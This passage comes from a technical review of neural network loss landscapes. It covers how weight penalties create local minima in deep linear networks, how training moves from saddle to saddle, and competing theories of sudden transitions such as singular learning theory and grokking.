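The penalty turns a saddle into a local minimum only if no other network of the same rank has a lower error. A network that has learned the feature with η = 0.55 but not the one with η = 0.95 can lower its loss by tilting its first and last weight matrices towards the stronger feature. The Hessian has an eigenvalue of 2σ(0.55 − 0.95) in this direction, which is about −0.63 at β = 0.05. A network that has already learned the strongest features cannot lower its loss this way.

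The network could still improve by adding a feature, but the penalty keeps it from starting. A feature requires three new entries. If each equals ε, the error falls by about 2ηε³ and the penalty rises by 3βε². For small ε, the rise in the penalty is larger than the fall in the error, whatever the values of η and β, so the network is at a local minimum.

With one hidden layer, the new entries lower the error by 2ηε² and raise the penalty by 2βε², so the saddle remains a saddle until β exceeds the strength of the strongest missing feature. At every β, such a network has a single minimum, apart from equivalent settings of the weights, so it has no metastable states or hysteresis.

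As β shrinks to zero, each local minimum of a network with two or more hidden layers moves to the corresponding balanced saddle of the unpenalised error, and these balanced saddles are of higher order. In the three-weight network with error (abc − 1)², both (0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) are saddles with zero output, but only (0, 0, 0) is balanced. The error near (0, 0, 1) is roughly 1 − 2ab, which makes it a strict saddle. No minimum moves to it as β shrinks, because any penalty immediately pulls the third weight towards zero.

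Wang and Jacot studied linear networks that fill in the missing entries of a matrix, and found that those with one hidden layer also have only global minima and strict saddles. Networks with more hidden layers have several local minima of different ranks, one of which is always at the origin. If the penalty is small enough, every other critical point is a strict saddle or a local maximum. *A Complete Loss Landscape Analysis of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization* (2025) rules out local maxima for the closely related problem of approximating a given matrix by a product, provided at least one layer has two or more units.

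These results change the role of the saddle in the account by Ersoy and colleagues. When β passes 0.213 and the feature with η = 0.55 vanishes, the network falls into a minimum that grew out of a saddle of the error, rather than crossing a saddle. At that original saddle, only the strongest feature has been learned. As β goes to zero, the barrier next to the minimum merges with the same saddle, as in the three-weight network. Each jump in a deep linear network therefore traces back to a saddle of the error, as the account requires, unlike the jump in the one-weight example.

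The link is looser when the inputs have unequal variances. Suppose that one feature has η = 0.5 and κ = 1 and another has η = 0.4 and κ = 0.25. Without a penalty, learning a feature lowers the error by η²/κ, which is 0.25 for the first and 0.64 for the second, so the best rank-1 network learns the second. Yet with one hidden layer, the critical values of β are 0.5 and 0.4, so at β = 0.45 the best network has learned only the first feature, which is not the one at the best rank-1 saddle. With two hidden layers, the equal-loss points are 0.157 and 0.186, so the features disappear in the reverse order.

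### Curvature at the minima

Ladewig and colleagues also derived all the eigenvalues of the Hessian at these minima for inputs of variance 1. The example network has two hidden layers of three units each and 27 weights in total, so its Hessian has 27 eigenvalues. They fall into four groups, whose sizes depend on how many features the network has learned.

| Features learned | Zero | 2β | 4β | Dependent on the data |
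|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 12 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 12 | 9 |

Zero eigenvalues come from rotations of the hidden units. If one matrix rotates them and the next matrix undoes the rotation, neither the output nor the weight norm changes. Eigenvalues of 4β come from changes that unbalance neighbouring layers. These changes increase the norm but leave the output unchanged to first order. An eigenvalue of 2β comes from adding an entry in a direction the network does not yet use. This changes the norm but not the product of the matrices.

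The remaining directions change what the network computes without changing its rank. Some alter the strength of a learned feature, and others turn the network away from a feature or exchange it for another. There are as many of them as there are independent ways to vary a matrix of that rank. At a minimum with one learned feature, only five of the 27 eigenvalues belong to these directions, and the other 22 lie between zero and 4β. A Hessian with mostly tiny eigenvalues is therefore normal for a weakly penalised linear network and does not indicate a nearby transition.

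The eigenvalue for changes in the strength of a learned feature does serve as a warning. For two hidden layers, it is 6σ⁴ − 2β and reaches zero exactly where the learned state vanishes, at σ³ = η/4. But at the equal-loss point it is still 4β, or about 1.48 for the strongest feature. Measuring the curvature at a trained network can therefore show that its present state is about to disappear, but not that a better minimum exists elsewhere.

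With one hidden layer, the curvature eigenvalue for changes in a learned strength is 4(η − β), and the smallest eigenvalue for adding an unlearned feature is 2(β − η). The first falls to zero as β rises to the transition at β = η, and the second as β falls to it.

### Why a noiseless network stays at the origin

In the one-weight example, the hysteresis loop closed when the inner minimum vanished at β = 0.615. A linear network with two or more hidden layers has no such point, because the origin is a local minimum at every positive penalty. Ziyin and colleagues proved this for a single output, and the ε³ argument extends it to several. If β rises slowly to 0.5 and then falls again, a noiseless network loses its three features at β = 0.095, 0.213 and 0.441 and never regains them. It stays at the origin even at β = 0, because the gradient there is zero.

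In a network with one hidden layer, by contrast, the origin becomes a saddle again once β falls below 0.95, and even the slightest disturbance along the strongest feature starts to grow.

The barriers also make the result of training depend on the initial weights. At β = 0.05, with two hidden layers, the barriers for the three features are at σ = 0.053, 0.091 and 0.169. If σ starts at 0.1 for every feature and the singular vectors are aligned, gradient flow learns the two stronger features and drives the third to zero. The lowest minimum at this β has all three features, so the network would end in a metastable state even though β never changes.

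Ziyin and Ueda saw this dependence when they trained a network with two hidden layers, using initial weights with a standard deviation of either 0.3 or 0.01. Over a wide range of penalties, one of the two starting points led to a local minimum that was not the lowest. The larger initial weights tended to lead to the solution in which the network had learned something. Ziyin and colleagues conclude that common initialisation schemes can start a network inside the region around the origin from which training fails. These schemes choose the size of the weights from the width of the layers, but the size of the region also depends on the data, and the problem can arise when the outputs depend only weakly on the inputs.

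One remedy is to make the penalty weaker near zero, which Ziyin and Ueda did by raising the weight norm to the power n + 1 instead of squaring it. Close to the origin, this penalty is smaller than the fall in the error, which is of order n in the weights, so the origin becomes a saddle. In their simulations, networks learned even at very high penalty strengths, though they could take a long time to leave the origin. Mini-batch noise can also move a network out of a local minimum, but Wang and Jacot proved that in matrix completion, with a small penalty and learning rate, the noise moves it only to minima of lower rank.

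### Conditions behind the exact results

Each feature has its own transition only if the features have distinct critical values. Two features with the same η and κ vanish together in a single jump. The hidden layers must also be at least as wide as the smaller of the input and output layers, or the architecture limits how many features the network can learn.

Alignment is a stronger restriction, since real data rarely satisfy it exactly. Without it, the directions the network learns rotate as β changes, and the features no longer have separate potentials. For one hidden layer, Ladewig and colleagues find that the onset remains at the largest singular value of the input-output covariance matrix, but they give no general formula for the later transitions. They expect the number of minima to stay the same but do not prove it.

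The equal-loss points concern the lowest minimum and do not depend on how the network was trained. Predictions of when a network actually jumps assume noise-free gradient flow.

The restriction to linear units matters most for applying the theory elsewhere. Near the origin, a network with a smooth activation function such as tanh is almost linear, and Ziyin and colleagues argue from this that the results about the onset carry over. The argument weakens as β falls and the weights grow, and the transitions below the onset occur in that regime. The error of a nonlinear network also depends on more than the covariances of the data, so the singular values of the input-output covariance matrix need not give the number of features the network can learn.

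## Theory of training without a penalty: moving from saddle to saddle

A positive penalty can trap a deep linear network at the origin, but when β = 0 the origin is only a saddle. A network that starts with small weights eventually escapes it, but the delay is longer for weaker features, so the error falls in steps.

### The wait for a single feature

Suppose that a linear network has n weight matrices and one feature of strength η to learn, and that its n weights all start at the same small value a₀. By symmetry they stay equal. If a is their common value, the learned strength is aⁿ, and gradient flow on the error ½(aⁿ − η)² changes each weight at the rate

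da/dt = aⁿ⁻¹(η − aⁿ)

Work on training dynamics usually includes the factor ½. The previous section's error lacks it, and using that error here would make everything below happen twice as fast.

While a is small, aⁿ hardly matters next to η, and the equation becomes da/dt = ηaⁿ⁻¹. With one hidden layer (n = 2), the weight grows exponentially, as a₀e^(ηt), and reaches its final value √η at

t ≈ (1/η) ln(√η/a₀)

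With two hidden layers (n = 3), the rate is ηa², so a tiny weight grows extremely slowly. The solution a = a₀/(1 − ηa₀t) stays small for most of the wait and then shoots up at

t ≈ 1/(ηa₀)

The table gives these waits for a₀ = 0.01. It also gives the duration of each drop in the error, defined here as the time the learned strength takes to rise from 10 to 90 per cent of η under the full equation.

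| Feature strength η | One hidden layer: wait | One hidden layer: drop | Two hidden layers: wait | Two hidden layers: drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 105 | 2.2 |
| 0.55 | 7.8 | 4.0 | 182 | 4.5 |
| 0.3 | 13.3 | 7.3 | 333 | 10.0 |

The estimates are good. With one hidden layer, the learned strength passes η/2 almost exactly at the time shown. With two hidden layers, it passes η/2 at times 104, 180 and 329.

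The error falls in clear steps with two hidden layers, but with one, each drop begins just before the previous one ends, so the error curve is bumpy rather than stepped. Smaller starting weights separate the drops because they lengthen the waits but not the drops themselves. If a₀ is a hundred times smaller, the wait for the strongest feature doubles with one hidden layer and grows a hundredfold with two. For larger n the wait is about 1/((n − 2)ηa₀ⁿ⁻²), or roughly 5,300 time units for the strongest feature with three hidden layers and a₀ = 0.01.

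### Several features at once

If the starting weights line up with the features, each feature follows its own copy of the equation. In the example with two hidden layers, the error stays near 3.00 until time 105, near 2.10 until 182 and near 1.80 until 333, when it falls to 1.71. The first three values are the errors at the saddles with zero, one and two features. At time 105, the weights for the second feature have grown only from 0.01 to 0.024, and their product is still close to zero, so the network stays near the saddle with one feature.

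*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) solved these equations for one hidden layer and found that the time to learn a feature is inversely proportional to its strength, up to a logarithmic factor. The solution assumes uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and starting weights already aligned with the features. Real networks start from random weights, so the features compete for the same hidden units.

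To see how much this matters, Saxe and colleagues simulated a task with 32 input patterns, each paired with 1,000 output values generated by a tree-like process. Linear networks with small random starting weights followed the predicted curves closely, though the competition delayed them somewhat. A network with the tanh activation function behaved similarly, but they cautioned that this probably depends on the task.

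They also found that depth alone does not cause long waits. They trained linear networks with between 1 and 98 hidden layers on MNIST, tuning the learning rate for each depth, and the number of training steps levelled off as depth increased. At every depth, they fixed the starting value of the product of the weights at 0.001, rather than the starting values of the weights themselves. A product of 99 equal weights has that value if each is about 0.93, so such a network does not start near the origin, and the result does not contradict the formula for larger n.

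### What is known for random starting weights

In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021) replaced the aligned start with random Gaussian weights multiplied by a factor α, and let α shrink to zero. The time needed to leave the origin then grows like ln(1/α) with one hidden layer and like 1/α^(n−2) with more, in line with the single-feature formulas. They proved that the network leaves along a path on which every weight matrix has rank 1. Apart from a rotation of the hidden units, this is the path a network with one unit per hidden layer would take, and it ends at a critical point of rank 1.

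The theorem holds for any convex error of the product matrix W, provided one direction has a steeper initial slope than all the others. It holds with certainty for up to two hidden layers. For deeper networks, the proof guarantees it only with probability one half, because Jacot and colleagues could not rule out that gradient flow gets stuck at the origin or at saddles connected to it.

The conjecture is that after the rank-1 saddle, the network visits saddles of rank 2, 3 and so on until it reaches a minimum. A proof would have to address two problems. First, the network might approach the rank-1 saddle from a direction along which it cannot leave efficiently, though adding a little random noise near the saddle would solve this. Second, in networks with more than one hidden layer, the rank-1 saddle has a different shape from the origin, since the error curves upward in the directions that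 alter the feature already learned and is flat to second order in those that lead out.

Their simulations support the conjecture. A network with three hidden layers of 100 units, trained to fill in a 10-by-10 matrix of rank 3, went through three plateaus before converging. For random starting weights, the first step of the staircase is proven, while the later steps are supported by simulations and a plausible argument.

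### ReLU networks

ReLU networks need different methods because their error has no second derivatives at the origin, so the Hessian cannot describe the saddle there. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2025) uses a scaling property instead. Near the origin of a network with L weight matrices, multiplying all the weights by λ multiplies the change in the error by λᴸ. The direction of the weight vector therefore changes much faster than its length. The direction settles on an "escape direction", and the network then moves outward in a nearly straight line, with the same exponential or power-law waits as a linear network.

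Bantzis and colleagues proved that along the fastest escape direction the deeper layers are almost rank 1. In layer ℓ, the largest singular value exceeds the others by a factor of order ℓ^(1/4), and the ReLU function has less and less effect as ℓ grows. The first few layers can be more complicated. For one small data set they constructed, the first weight matrix has rank 2 and all later ones have rank 1. Counting ranks, which works for linear networks, is therefore the wrong measure here. They propose instead the bottleneck rank, the smallest number of intermediate values through which the network's function can pass, and conjecture that it rises in steps during training.

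The theorem describes the fastest way out of the origin, but training can escape in a slower direction. The theorem also covers only the first saddle. For deep ReLU networks, the evidence for the later part of the staircase comes from simulations by other groups.

### Predicting the order and timing of the drops

*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) gives a procedure that predicts the whole sequence for networks with one hidden layer. The procedure requires very small starting weights, squared error and an activation function that is zero at zero. At any moment, some hidden units are active and the rest are dormant, with weights too small to affect the output. The active units alone determine the residual, which is the difference between the correct output and the network's output. A dormant unit's utility is the average product of its output and this residual.

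The procedure alternates between two phases. During a plateau, each dormant unit turns towards the direction of greatest utility and slowly grows, until one reaches a size of order 1 and becomes active. The active units then adjust together until they reach a minimum of the error with the dormant units held at zero. This lowers the error and changes the residual, and the next plateau begins.

Kunin and colleagues proved that this procedure reproduces gradient flow as the starting weights approach zero, but their proof covers only diagonal linear networks, where each input has its own pair of weights. For fully connected linear networks, they conjecture that training visits the best solution of each rank in turn. Their simulations fit the conjecture, including in a case where the alignment condition fails.

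Their most striking application is to a nonlinear network, with 18 hidden units and a squaring activation function, trained to add numbers modulo 20. The network received each number as a shifted copy of a fixed pattern, the sum of three cosine waves with Fourier coefficients of 10, 5 and 2.5. It learned the waves one at a time, strongest first. According to the theory, the error should start at 6.56 and pause at 1.56 and 0.31. Halving a coefficient should also make the minimum wait eight times as long for units of the same starting size. Running the procedure numerically from the same starting weights closely reproduced the training run. The derivation assumes, as a simplification, that all the units for one wave become active together.

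They acknowledge that error curves in practice often show no visible steps, and suggest that a smooth curve may be the sum of many small steps. That may be right, but a smooth curve alone is not evidence for it, because many other processes would also produce one.

Sudden learning of this kind also occurs with mini-batch noise. In *SGD Learning on Neural Networks* (2023), Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz studied functions that depend on only a few of d inputs. They proved that, for a class of such functions and Gaussian data, a network with one hidden layer finds the relevant inputs in sequence, moving from saddle to saddle. The proof requires technical changes to the usual training procedure. Their central conjecture is that training time grows as a power of d, with a larger power when the network has to find several inputs at once instead of building on those it already uses.

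### Which architectures learn in steps

In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) look for a common cause. They count hidden neurons, convolutional kernels and attention heads all as "units", and call a solution simple if it takes only a few units to express.

Their first result is that every critical point of a narrow network gives rise to critical points of any wider network with the same architecture. One can construct these by copying a unit and dividing its output weight between the two copies, or by adding a unit whose weights are zero. Both methods leave the network's function unchanged and the gradient at zero. If the narrow network cannot fit the data, the resulting points are usually saddles of the wider one. The result extends Fukumizu and Amari's observation to convolutional and attention layers.

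The construction works for any data set, so the idea that the data shape the basins is only partly true. The architecture alone guarantees that the nested critical points exist. The data determine the error at each one and, in linear networks, how long training stays near it.

Saddles affect training only when the network comes close to them, and Zhang and colleagues use symmetry to explain why it does. Two units with identical weights have identical gradients, so they remain identical for the rest of training. A network with such a constraint can compute only what a narrower network can, and it moves towards one of the narrower network's critical points. In a network with one hidden layer, two mechanisms can bring weights that start out random close to satisfying such a constraint.

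In linear networks, the strongest feature grows fastest in all units at once. By the time its weights are of order 1, those of the next feature are of order ε^(1−η₂/η₁), where ε is the size of the starting weights. For η₁ = 0.95, η₂ = 0.55 and ε = 0.01, this is 0.14. The weight matrices are then close to rank 1, and a smaller ε would bring them closer.

In networks whose units are quadratic in their input weights, one unit outgrows the others. Linear self-attention, a simplified form of the attention layer in transformers, is one such network. For example, if units grow according to dv/dt = v², a unit that starts at 0.01 reaches 1 at time 99, while one that starts at 0.005 has only roughly doubled to 0.0099.

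The two mechanisms lead to different predictions, which simulations with three features matched. Adding hidden units barely changed the error curve of a linear network but shortened the plateaus of linear self-attention, because the largest of many random starting values lie closer together than the largest of a few. Making all three features equally strong removed every plateau of the linear network except the first, but the self-attention model kept its plateaus because its units still started at different sizes.

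This analysis gives two conditions for saddle-to-saddle dynamics. The starting weights must lie near a constrained set with too few effective units to fit the data, and the route out of each saddle must follow a constrained set with only a few more effective units. A linear network with a single output fails the first condition because one unit is enough to fit the data. Its error drops once during training, just as it has one transition in β.

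Networks with tanh units generally fail the second condition. With small weights they are nearly linear, so their weight matrices first approach rank 1. But units with proportional weights do not stay proportional under tanh, as they would under a linear function, so training does not push the network towards the one-unit saddle. We therefore shouldn't expect tanh networks in general to produce the stepwise curves that Saxe and colleagues obtained. This matters for the Potsdam group's evidence because their digit network uses the sigmoid, another S-shaped function.

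The analysis of critical points and constraints also applies to deep networks, but the analysis of the two mechanisms does not. Even so, many of the simulated deep networks learned in steps.

Simple functions are also not always easy to learn. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (Singh, De Llanza and Buckley, 2026) considers the product of k out of D inputs, each equal to 1 or −1. A few hidden units can compute this product once the right inputs are known. But when the gradient is noisy, finding those inputs can require a far more varied set of hidden units at the start of training, and the required variety grows as a power of D. The hidden layer may therefore have to start out complex, even if the network's function gains complexity in steps.

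### The same saddles in time and under a penalty

For the example with two hidden layers, the transitions in time and in β can be set side by side.

| Features learned | Error at β = 0 | Time spent there from a₀ = 0.01 | β at which this is the lowest minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3.00 | 0 to 105 | above 0.371 |
| 0.95 | 2.10 | 105 to 182 | 0.179 to 0.371 |
| 0.95 and 0.55 | 1.80 | 182 to 333 | 0.080 to 0.179 |
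| all three | 1.71 | from 333 on | below 0.080 |

The correspondence extends beyond the order of the rows. Jacot and colleagues point out that every saddle on their conjectured path is balanced, because the path begins at the origin, which is balanced, and gradient flow without a penalty conserves balance. The balanced saddles with the strongest features are the ones that a small penalty turns into local minima. Ladewig and colleagues drew the resulting staircase by moving through weight space in straight lines. They raised one entry in each of the three weight matrices together until the strongest feature was complete, then did the same for the next. In the limit of small, aligned starting weights, training follows this same route.

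Stopping training early therefore has an effect similar to a larger β, as Ladewig and colleagues also note. By time t, a network with one hidden layer has learned the features whose strength exceeds about ln(1/a₀)/t, while a penalty preserves those whose strength exceeds β. Stopping at time t thus selects roughly the same features as training to the end with β = ln(1/a₀)/t.

Early stopping and the penalty do not select identical networks. With two hidden layers, a run stopped at time 150 has learned the strongest feature at nearly its full strength of 0.95. The lowest minimum at β = 0.25 contains the same feature at a strength of only 0.66, because the penalty also weakens the features it keeps.

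### Where the comparison breaks down

Large starting weights remove the plateaus but do not shift the transitions in β. Jacot and colleagues varied the variance of the starting weights, w^(−γ), in linear networks with w units per hidden layer. If γ is below 1, a wide network starts very close to a global minimum and far from every saddle, and its error decays in one smooth exponential descent. If γ is above 1, it starts close to a saddle, and the plateaus lengthen as the network gets wider. Saxe and colleagues describe random initialisation with a variance of 1/w as a common choice. This is the boundary case, γ = 1, where plateaus can still occur but do not lengthen with width.

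The size of the starting weights also affects the final result. When Jacot and colleagues trained networks to reconstruct a 30-by-30 matrix of rank 1 from a fifth of its entries, small starting weights led to nearly perfect reconstructions, while large ones led to matrices of almost full rank that predicted the missing entries no better than guessing zero for all of them.

Plateaus can still occur when training starts far from any saddle. When Zhang and colleagues gave linear networks large starting weights of low rank, plus a small disturbance, the error first fell exponentially and then went through plateaus. When the starting rank already matched the number of features, the error fell exponentially without plateaus, although the network did learn the features. We therefore cannot reliably infer what happened in the weights from the shape of an error curve.

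Even a weak penalty can stop a network from learning. With two hidden layers and a₀ = 0.01, a network trained without a penalty learns all three features. Adding a penalty of β = 0.01 puts the barriers for all three above the starting weights, so the network learns nothing.

Training without a penalty can also learn features in a different order from the one in which they enter the lowest minimum as β decreases. Of the two features from the previous section whose inputs have unequal variances, one has η = 0.5 and κ = 1, and the other has η = 0.4 and κ = 0.25. With two hidden layers and a₀ = 0.01, their waits are 200 and 250, since early growth depends only on η. A run that stops at time 225 has learned only the feature with η = 0.5, whereas the lowest minimum for β between 0.157 and 0.186 contains only the feature with η = 0.4. With a single hidden layer, η determines both orders, so they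 agree.

Outside linear networks, it is uncertain whether a match even exists, as the one-weight example shows. Ersoy and colleagues left open how the path under a rising penalty relates to the path of a training run. The equations above settle this question for deep linear networks with aligned data and small, aligned starting weights, but not for the digit network, whose sigmoid units fall outside these results.

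## Theories that explain sudden transitions without saddle points

Outside deep linear networks, a sudden change does not prove that a network has passed a saddle of the error. Other theories trace such changes to the volume of weight space, the equilibrium of noisy training, the slow shrinking of the weights or the spectrum of the weight matrices. Some contradict the saddle account, while others describe the same events in different terms.

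### Singular learning theory

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory uses Bayesian statistics to assign a probability to every setting θ of the weights, rather than following one network through training. This probability, the posterior, is proportional to e^(−nE(θ)) times a prior, where n is the number of training examples and E is the average error per example. The prior expresses what one assumes about the weights before seeing any data. A region of weight space can therefore be probable because its best network fits well, or because it contains many networks that fit almost as well as its best one.

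To measure the second effect, let V(ε) be the volume of weight settings in the region whose error is within ε of the region's minimum. As ε shrinks, V falls roughly as ε^λ, where the exponent λ is called the local learning coefficient. If the error is quadratic in all d directions around the minimum, λ is d/2. A direction in which the error does not change contributes nothing, and a direction in which the error grows as the fourth power contributes ¼ instead of ½. A region with a low λ is therefore highly degenerate, meaning that the weights can change in many ways almost without increasing the error. Unlike the eigenvalues of the Hessian, λ does not depend on how steep the quadratic directions are.

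Summed over a region, the posterior is about e^(−F), where

F = nE + λ log n

and E is now the region's lowest error (the literature usually writes L for it). The region with the smallest F holds most of the probability. Because n grows faster than log n, more data shift the preference from regions with low λ to regions with low error. The shift is abrupt because the probability depends exponentially on F.

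*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) works this out for a network that compresses six inputs, only one of which is active at a time, into two hidden units and then reconstructs them. Each input corresponds to an arrow in the plane, and the paper proves that certain arrangements of the arrows into regular polygons are critical points of the error. The network represents all six inputs in the hexagon and only five in the pentagon.

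The network has 18 weights. Rotating the hexagon leaves the error unchanged, so 17 directions count and λ is 8.5. The pentagon leaves three more directions free, two for the unused arrow and one for the constant added to that output, so its λ is 7. The errors are 0.04819 for the hexagon and 0.06874 for the pentagon. The prior, a normal distribution with variance 1 for each weight, adds half the squared weight norm to F, which is 6.38 for the hexagon and 3.62 for the pentagon. The difference is

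F(hexagon) − F(pentagon) = −0.02055n + 1.5 ln n + 2.75

| Training examples n | Difference in F | Favoured solution |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 6.6 | pentagon, about 730 to 1 |
| 400 | 3.5 | pentagon, 34 to 1 |
| 601 | 0.0 | tie |
| 800 | −3.7 | hexagon, 39 to 1 |
| 1,000 | −7.4 | hexagon, about 1,700 to 1 |

When Chen and colleagues drew samples from the posterior, using ten data sets for each n, the switch appeared between 600 and 700 examples. This agrees with their prediction, but the prediction leaves out a factor of ½ that their printed probability model has in front of the squared error. With that factor, the tie would be near 1,320 examples, so the agreement depends on which version the sampler used.

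The prior acts as a weight penalty. Dividing F by n turns half the squared norm into β‖θ‖² with β = 1/(2n), so adding data lowers β. If F contained only the loss and this penalty, the pentagon and hexagon would tie at n = 2.75/0.02055, or 134 examples, which is the equal-loss point from the common-tangent formula. The difference in degeneracy moves the switch to 601 examples.

Singular learning theory is therefore compatible with the saddle account. It compares the same minima but also accounts for the volume around them. Their predictions differ at 400 examples, where the hexagon has the lower penalised loss, 0.064 against 0.078, but the pentagon has far more of the posterior. A network trained without noise from the hexagon would stay there, while a sampler that could move freely between the two minima would spend most of its time near the pentagon.

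The theory also does not describe how a network moves from one region to another. Chen and colleagues trained networks by mini-batch gradient descent on 1,000 examples, starting near a square arrangement. In the runs with sudden drops in error, the plateaus lay at critical points they had already classified, and the estimated λ rose whenever the error fell. They conjecture that every transition in training has a counterpart in the posterior, though their evidence was inconclusive for two of the transitions they observed. Not every transition in the posterior has a counterpart in training, since they never saw a training run move from the pentagon to the hexagon, although the posterior strongly favours the hexagon at this sample size. They suggest that the two regions may be too far apart or separated by a high barrier.

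### Degeneracy during transformer training

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tracked λ while training two transformers. One was a language model with two layers and about 3 million weights. The other, with about 50,000 weights, received pairs of inputs and outputs from an unknown linear function and had to predict the next output. To estimate λ, they added noise to the current weights, pulled them back towards their values before the noise, and measured the average rise in loss. A small rise indicates high degeneracy.

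They divided training into stages wherever the curve of λ levelled off, and then looked for changes in what the networks could do.

| Network | Training steps | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 0–900 | predicts the next token from the current one alone |
| Language model | 900–6,500 | learns common short sequences and uses position |
| Language model | 6,500–17,000 (two stages) | forms a circuit that finds earlier occurrences of a token and copies what followed |
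| Regression model | 0–1,000 | learns the best prediction that ignores the example pairs |
| Regression model | 1,000–40,000 | learns to use the example pairs |
| Regression model | 40,000–320,000 (two stages) | improves on typical inputs but gets worse on unusually large ones |

Both networks also had a final stage in which no significant change was found. Five runs of each network, with different random starting weights, divided into similar stages. Since the boundaries between stages were chosen from λ without looking at the networks' abilities, their match with changes in those abilities is fairly good evidence that λ tracks real changes.

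The Hessian was less informative. In the regression model, its trace and largest eigenvalue revealed only one of the four boundaries. Both quantities depend mostly on the largest eigenvalues, so they provide little information about nearly flat directions. A test of the saddle account that measures only the strongest curvature could miss a transition for the same reason.

λ fell in the third stage of the language model and in the third and fourth stages of the regression model. The networks became more degenerate, and in the regression model many weights in the final normalisation layer, which rescales the signals, shrank to zero. Hoogland and colleagues point out that saddle-to-saddle theory does not cover such stages, because it describes networks that grow more complex. Nor do the usual examples from singular learning theory, in which λ rises as the error falls. A drop in λ at constant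 error would lower F, but no full theory of these stages exists.

The evidence also shows only that changes in λ and in ability coincide, not that one causes the other. λ is defined only at a minimum, but it was estimated throughout training, when the network is usually not at one. The exact boundaries also depend on how much the λ curve was smoothed. A boundary is a pause in λ and need not be a plateau in the error. The saddle account requires that the gradient of the error nearly vanishes at the boundary and that the network then leaves along a descending direction. Measuring the gradient at these boundaries would show whether they are saddles.

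### Grokking as a first-order transition

*Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) studies networks with one hidden layer, trained with a weight penalty and constant random noise until their statistics reach equilibrium. The transitions it describes occur as the number of examples, the noise or the width of the network changes. The calculation does not involve training time.

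In one of their tasks, the network receives d random inputs and must learn a function that varies along a single direction. The function is linear in that direction, with a small cubic correction. For each hidden unit, let Φ be the overlap between its input weights and this direction. The probability of a given Φ is proportional to e^(−dS(Φ)), so when d is large nearly every unit sits at a lowest minimum of S. With few examples or strong noise, the only such minimum is at Φ = 0. What matters is the combination

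u = n²σₐ²/(σ⁴dN)

where N is the number of hidden units, σ² is the strength of the noise and σₐ² sets the size of the output weights. When u reaches about 30.2, two minima near Φ = 1 and Φ = −1 become as low as the one at zero, and some of the units move there. For 700 units, 3,000 examples and 150 inputs, this happens at a noise strength of 0.18. Ensembles of 200 simulated networks began to learn the cubic part near this value, and the change became sharper as the networks and data grew. In the limit of infinite width, where hidden units do not specialise, learning the cubic part would take about 500,000 examples.

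Each unit that aligns with the direction reduces the remaining error, which makes aligning less advantageous for the others. Aligned and unaligned units therefore coexist over a range of noise strengths, like droplets in a vapour. In the second task, addition modulo 401, this mixed phase persists as the noise strength falls from 0.227 to 0.175, and the deviation of the average output from the correct one shrinks by 30 per cent over that range.

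This theory has much in common with the saddle account. The function S has two kinds of minima separated by a barrier. In the modular task, the barrier arises as it does in a deep linear network, because near zero the penalty grows as the square of a unit's weights and the benefit only as the fourth power. But S describes a single unit after averaging over the noise, so its barrier is not a saddle of the error over all the weights.

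The two accounts differ most clearly in their predictions for very long training. Just above the critical noise strength, the equilibrium theory predicts that the network will not learn the cubic part however long it trains. If the only obstacle were a saddle of the error, the network would eventually get past it. The theory explains less about grokking than the paper's title suggests, because its main calculation averages over all possible inputs instead of summing over the training examples, which removes the difference between training and test performance. Rubin and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on separate experiments to show that the same changes in the hidden units occur with finite data sets.

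### Grokking as the relaxation of a glass

In *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025) reject the first-order interpretation. They studied a one-layer transformer on three arithmetic tasks modulo 67 and held back half of all number pairs for testing. The network groks two of the tasks and cannot learn the third. For each combination of training loss and test accuracy, they estimated the entropy, which is the logarithm of the volume of weight settings that produce that combination.

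Ordinary sampling would rarely visit low-entropy combinations. Their method, Wang–Landau molecular dynamics, moves the weights like particles and pushes them away from combinations they have already visited. Once the sampler visits all combinations about equally often, the record of these pushes gives each combination's entropy.

They argue that if grokking were a first-order transition, there should be an entropy barrier, with much less volume at intermediate test accuracies than on either side. They found no such barrier. They also found that, at the same training loss, the most common kind of network generalised much better than the networks training reached before grokking.

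They compare this to a liquid that cools too fast to crystallise and becomes a glass, which then slowly relaxes towards a more stable arrangement. Training likewise lowers the loss so quickly that the network ends up in an uncommon, memorising state, then later drifts towards the more common states that generalise. When they held the weight norm at 30, a value known to prevent grokking, the gap between trained and typical networks became much smaller. This fits the analogy, since a network that does not grok should already be close to equilibrium.

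The error landscape may have barriers even without an entropy barrier. Very different networks can share the same training loss and test accuracy, so two neighbouring points on the entropy map may be far apart in weight space. The abstract of a conference talk, also titled *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, describes gradient-based training as trapping networks in minima that do not generalise, which implies some obstacle. The absence of an entropy barrier also does not refute the theory of Rubin and colleagues, because their barrier concerns single hidden units. In the mixed phase, the network as a whole can change gradually while each unit jumps.

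The glass account contradicts the idea that a single barrier causes the delay. With a single barrier, a network that has settled into its minimum has the same chance of escaping at every step, however it got there. A glass's relaxation depends on how the glass was cooled, and it slows as the glass ages. Networks that reach the same training loss at different speeds should therefore have about the same delay before the transition if they face the same barrier, but not if they behave like glasses.

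### Grokking as the slow shrinking of the weights

Another explanation of the delay involves no barrier. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier et al., 2025) analyses gradient flow with a very weak weight penalty. The network first moves as if there were no penalty, until it reaches a connected set of critical points of the error, such as the set of all networks that fit the training data perfectly. It then drifts along this set towards smaller weights, on a time scale inversely proportional to the penalty's strength. During the drift, the error on the training data hardly changes, but performance on new data can improve considerably. Experiments on synthetic regression tasks support this mechanism.

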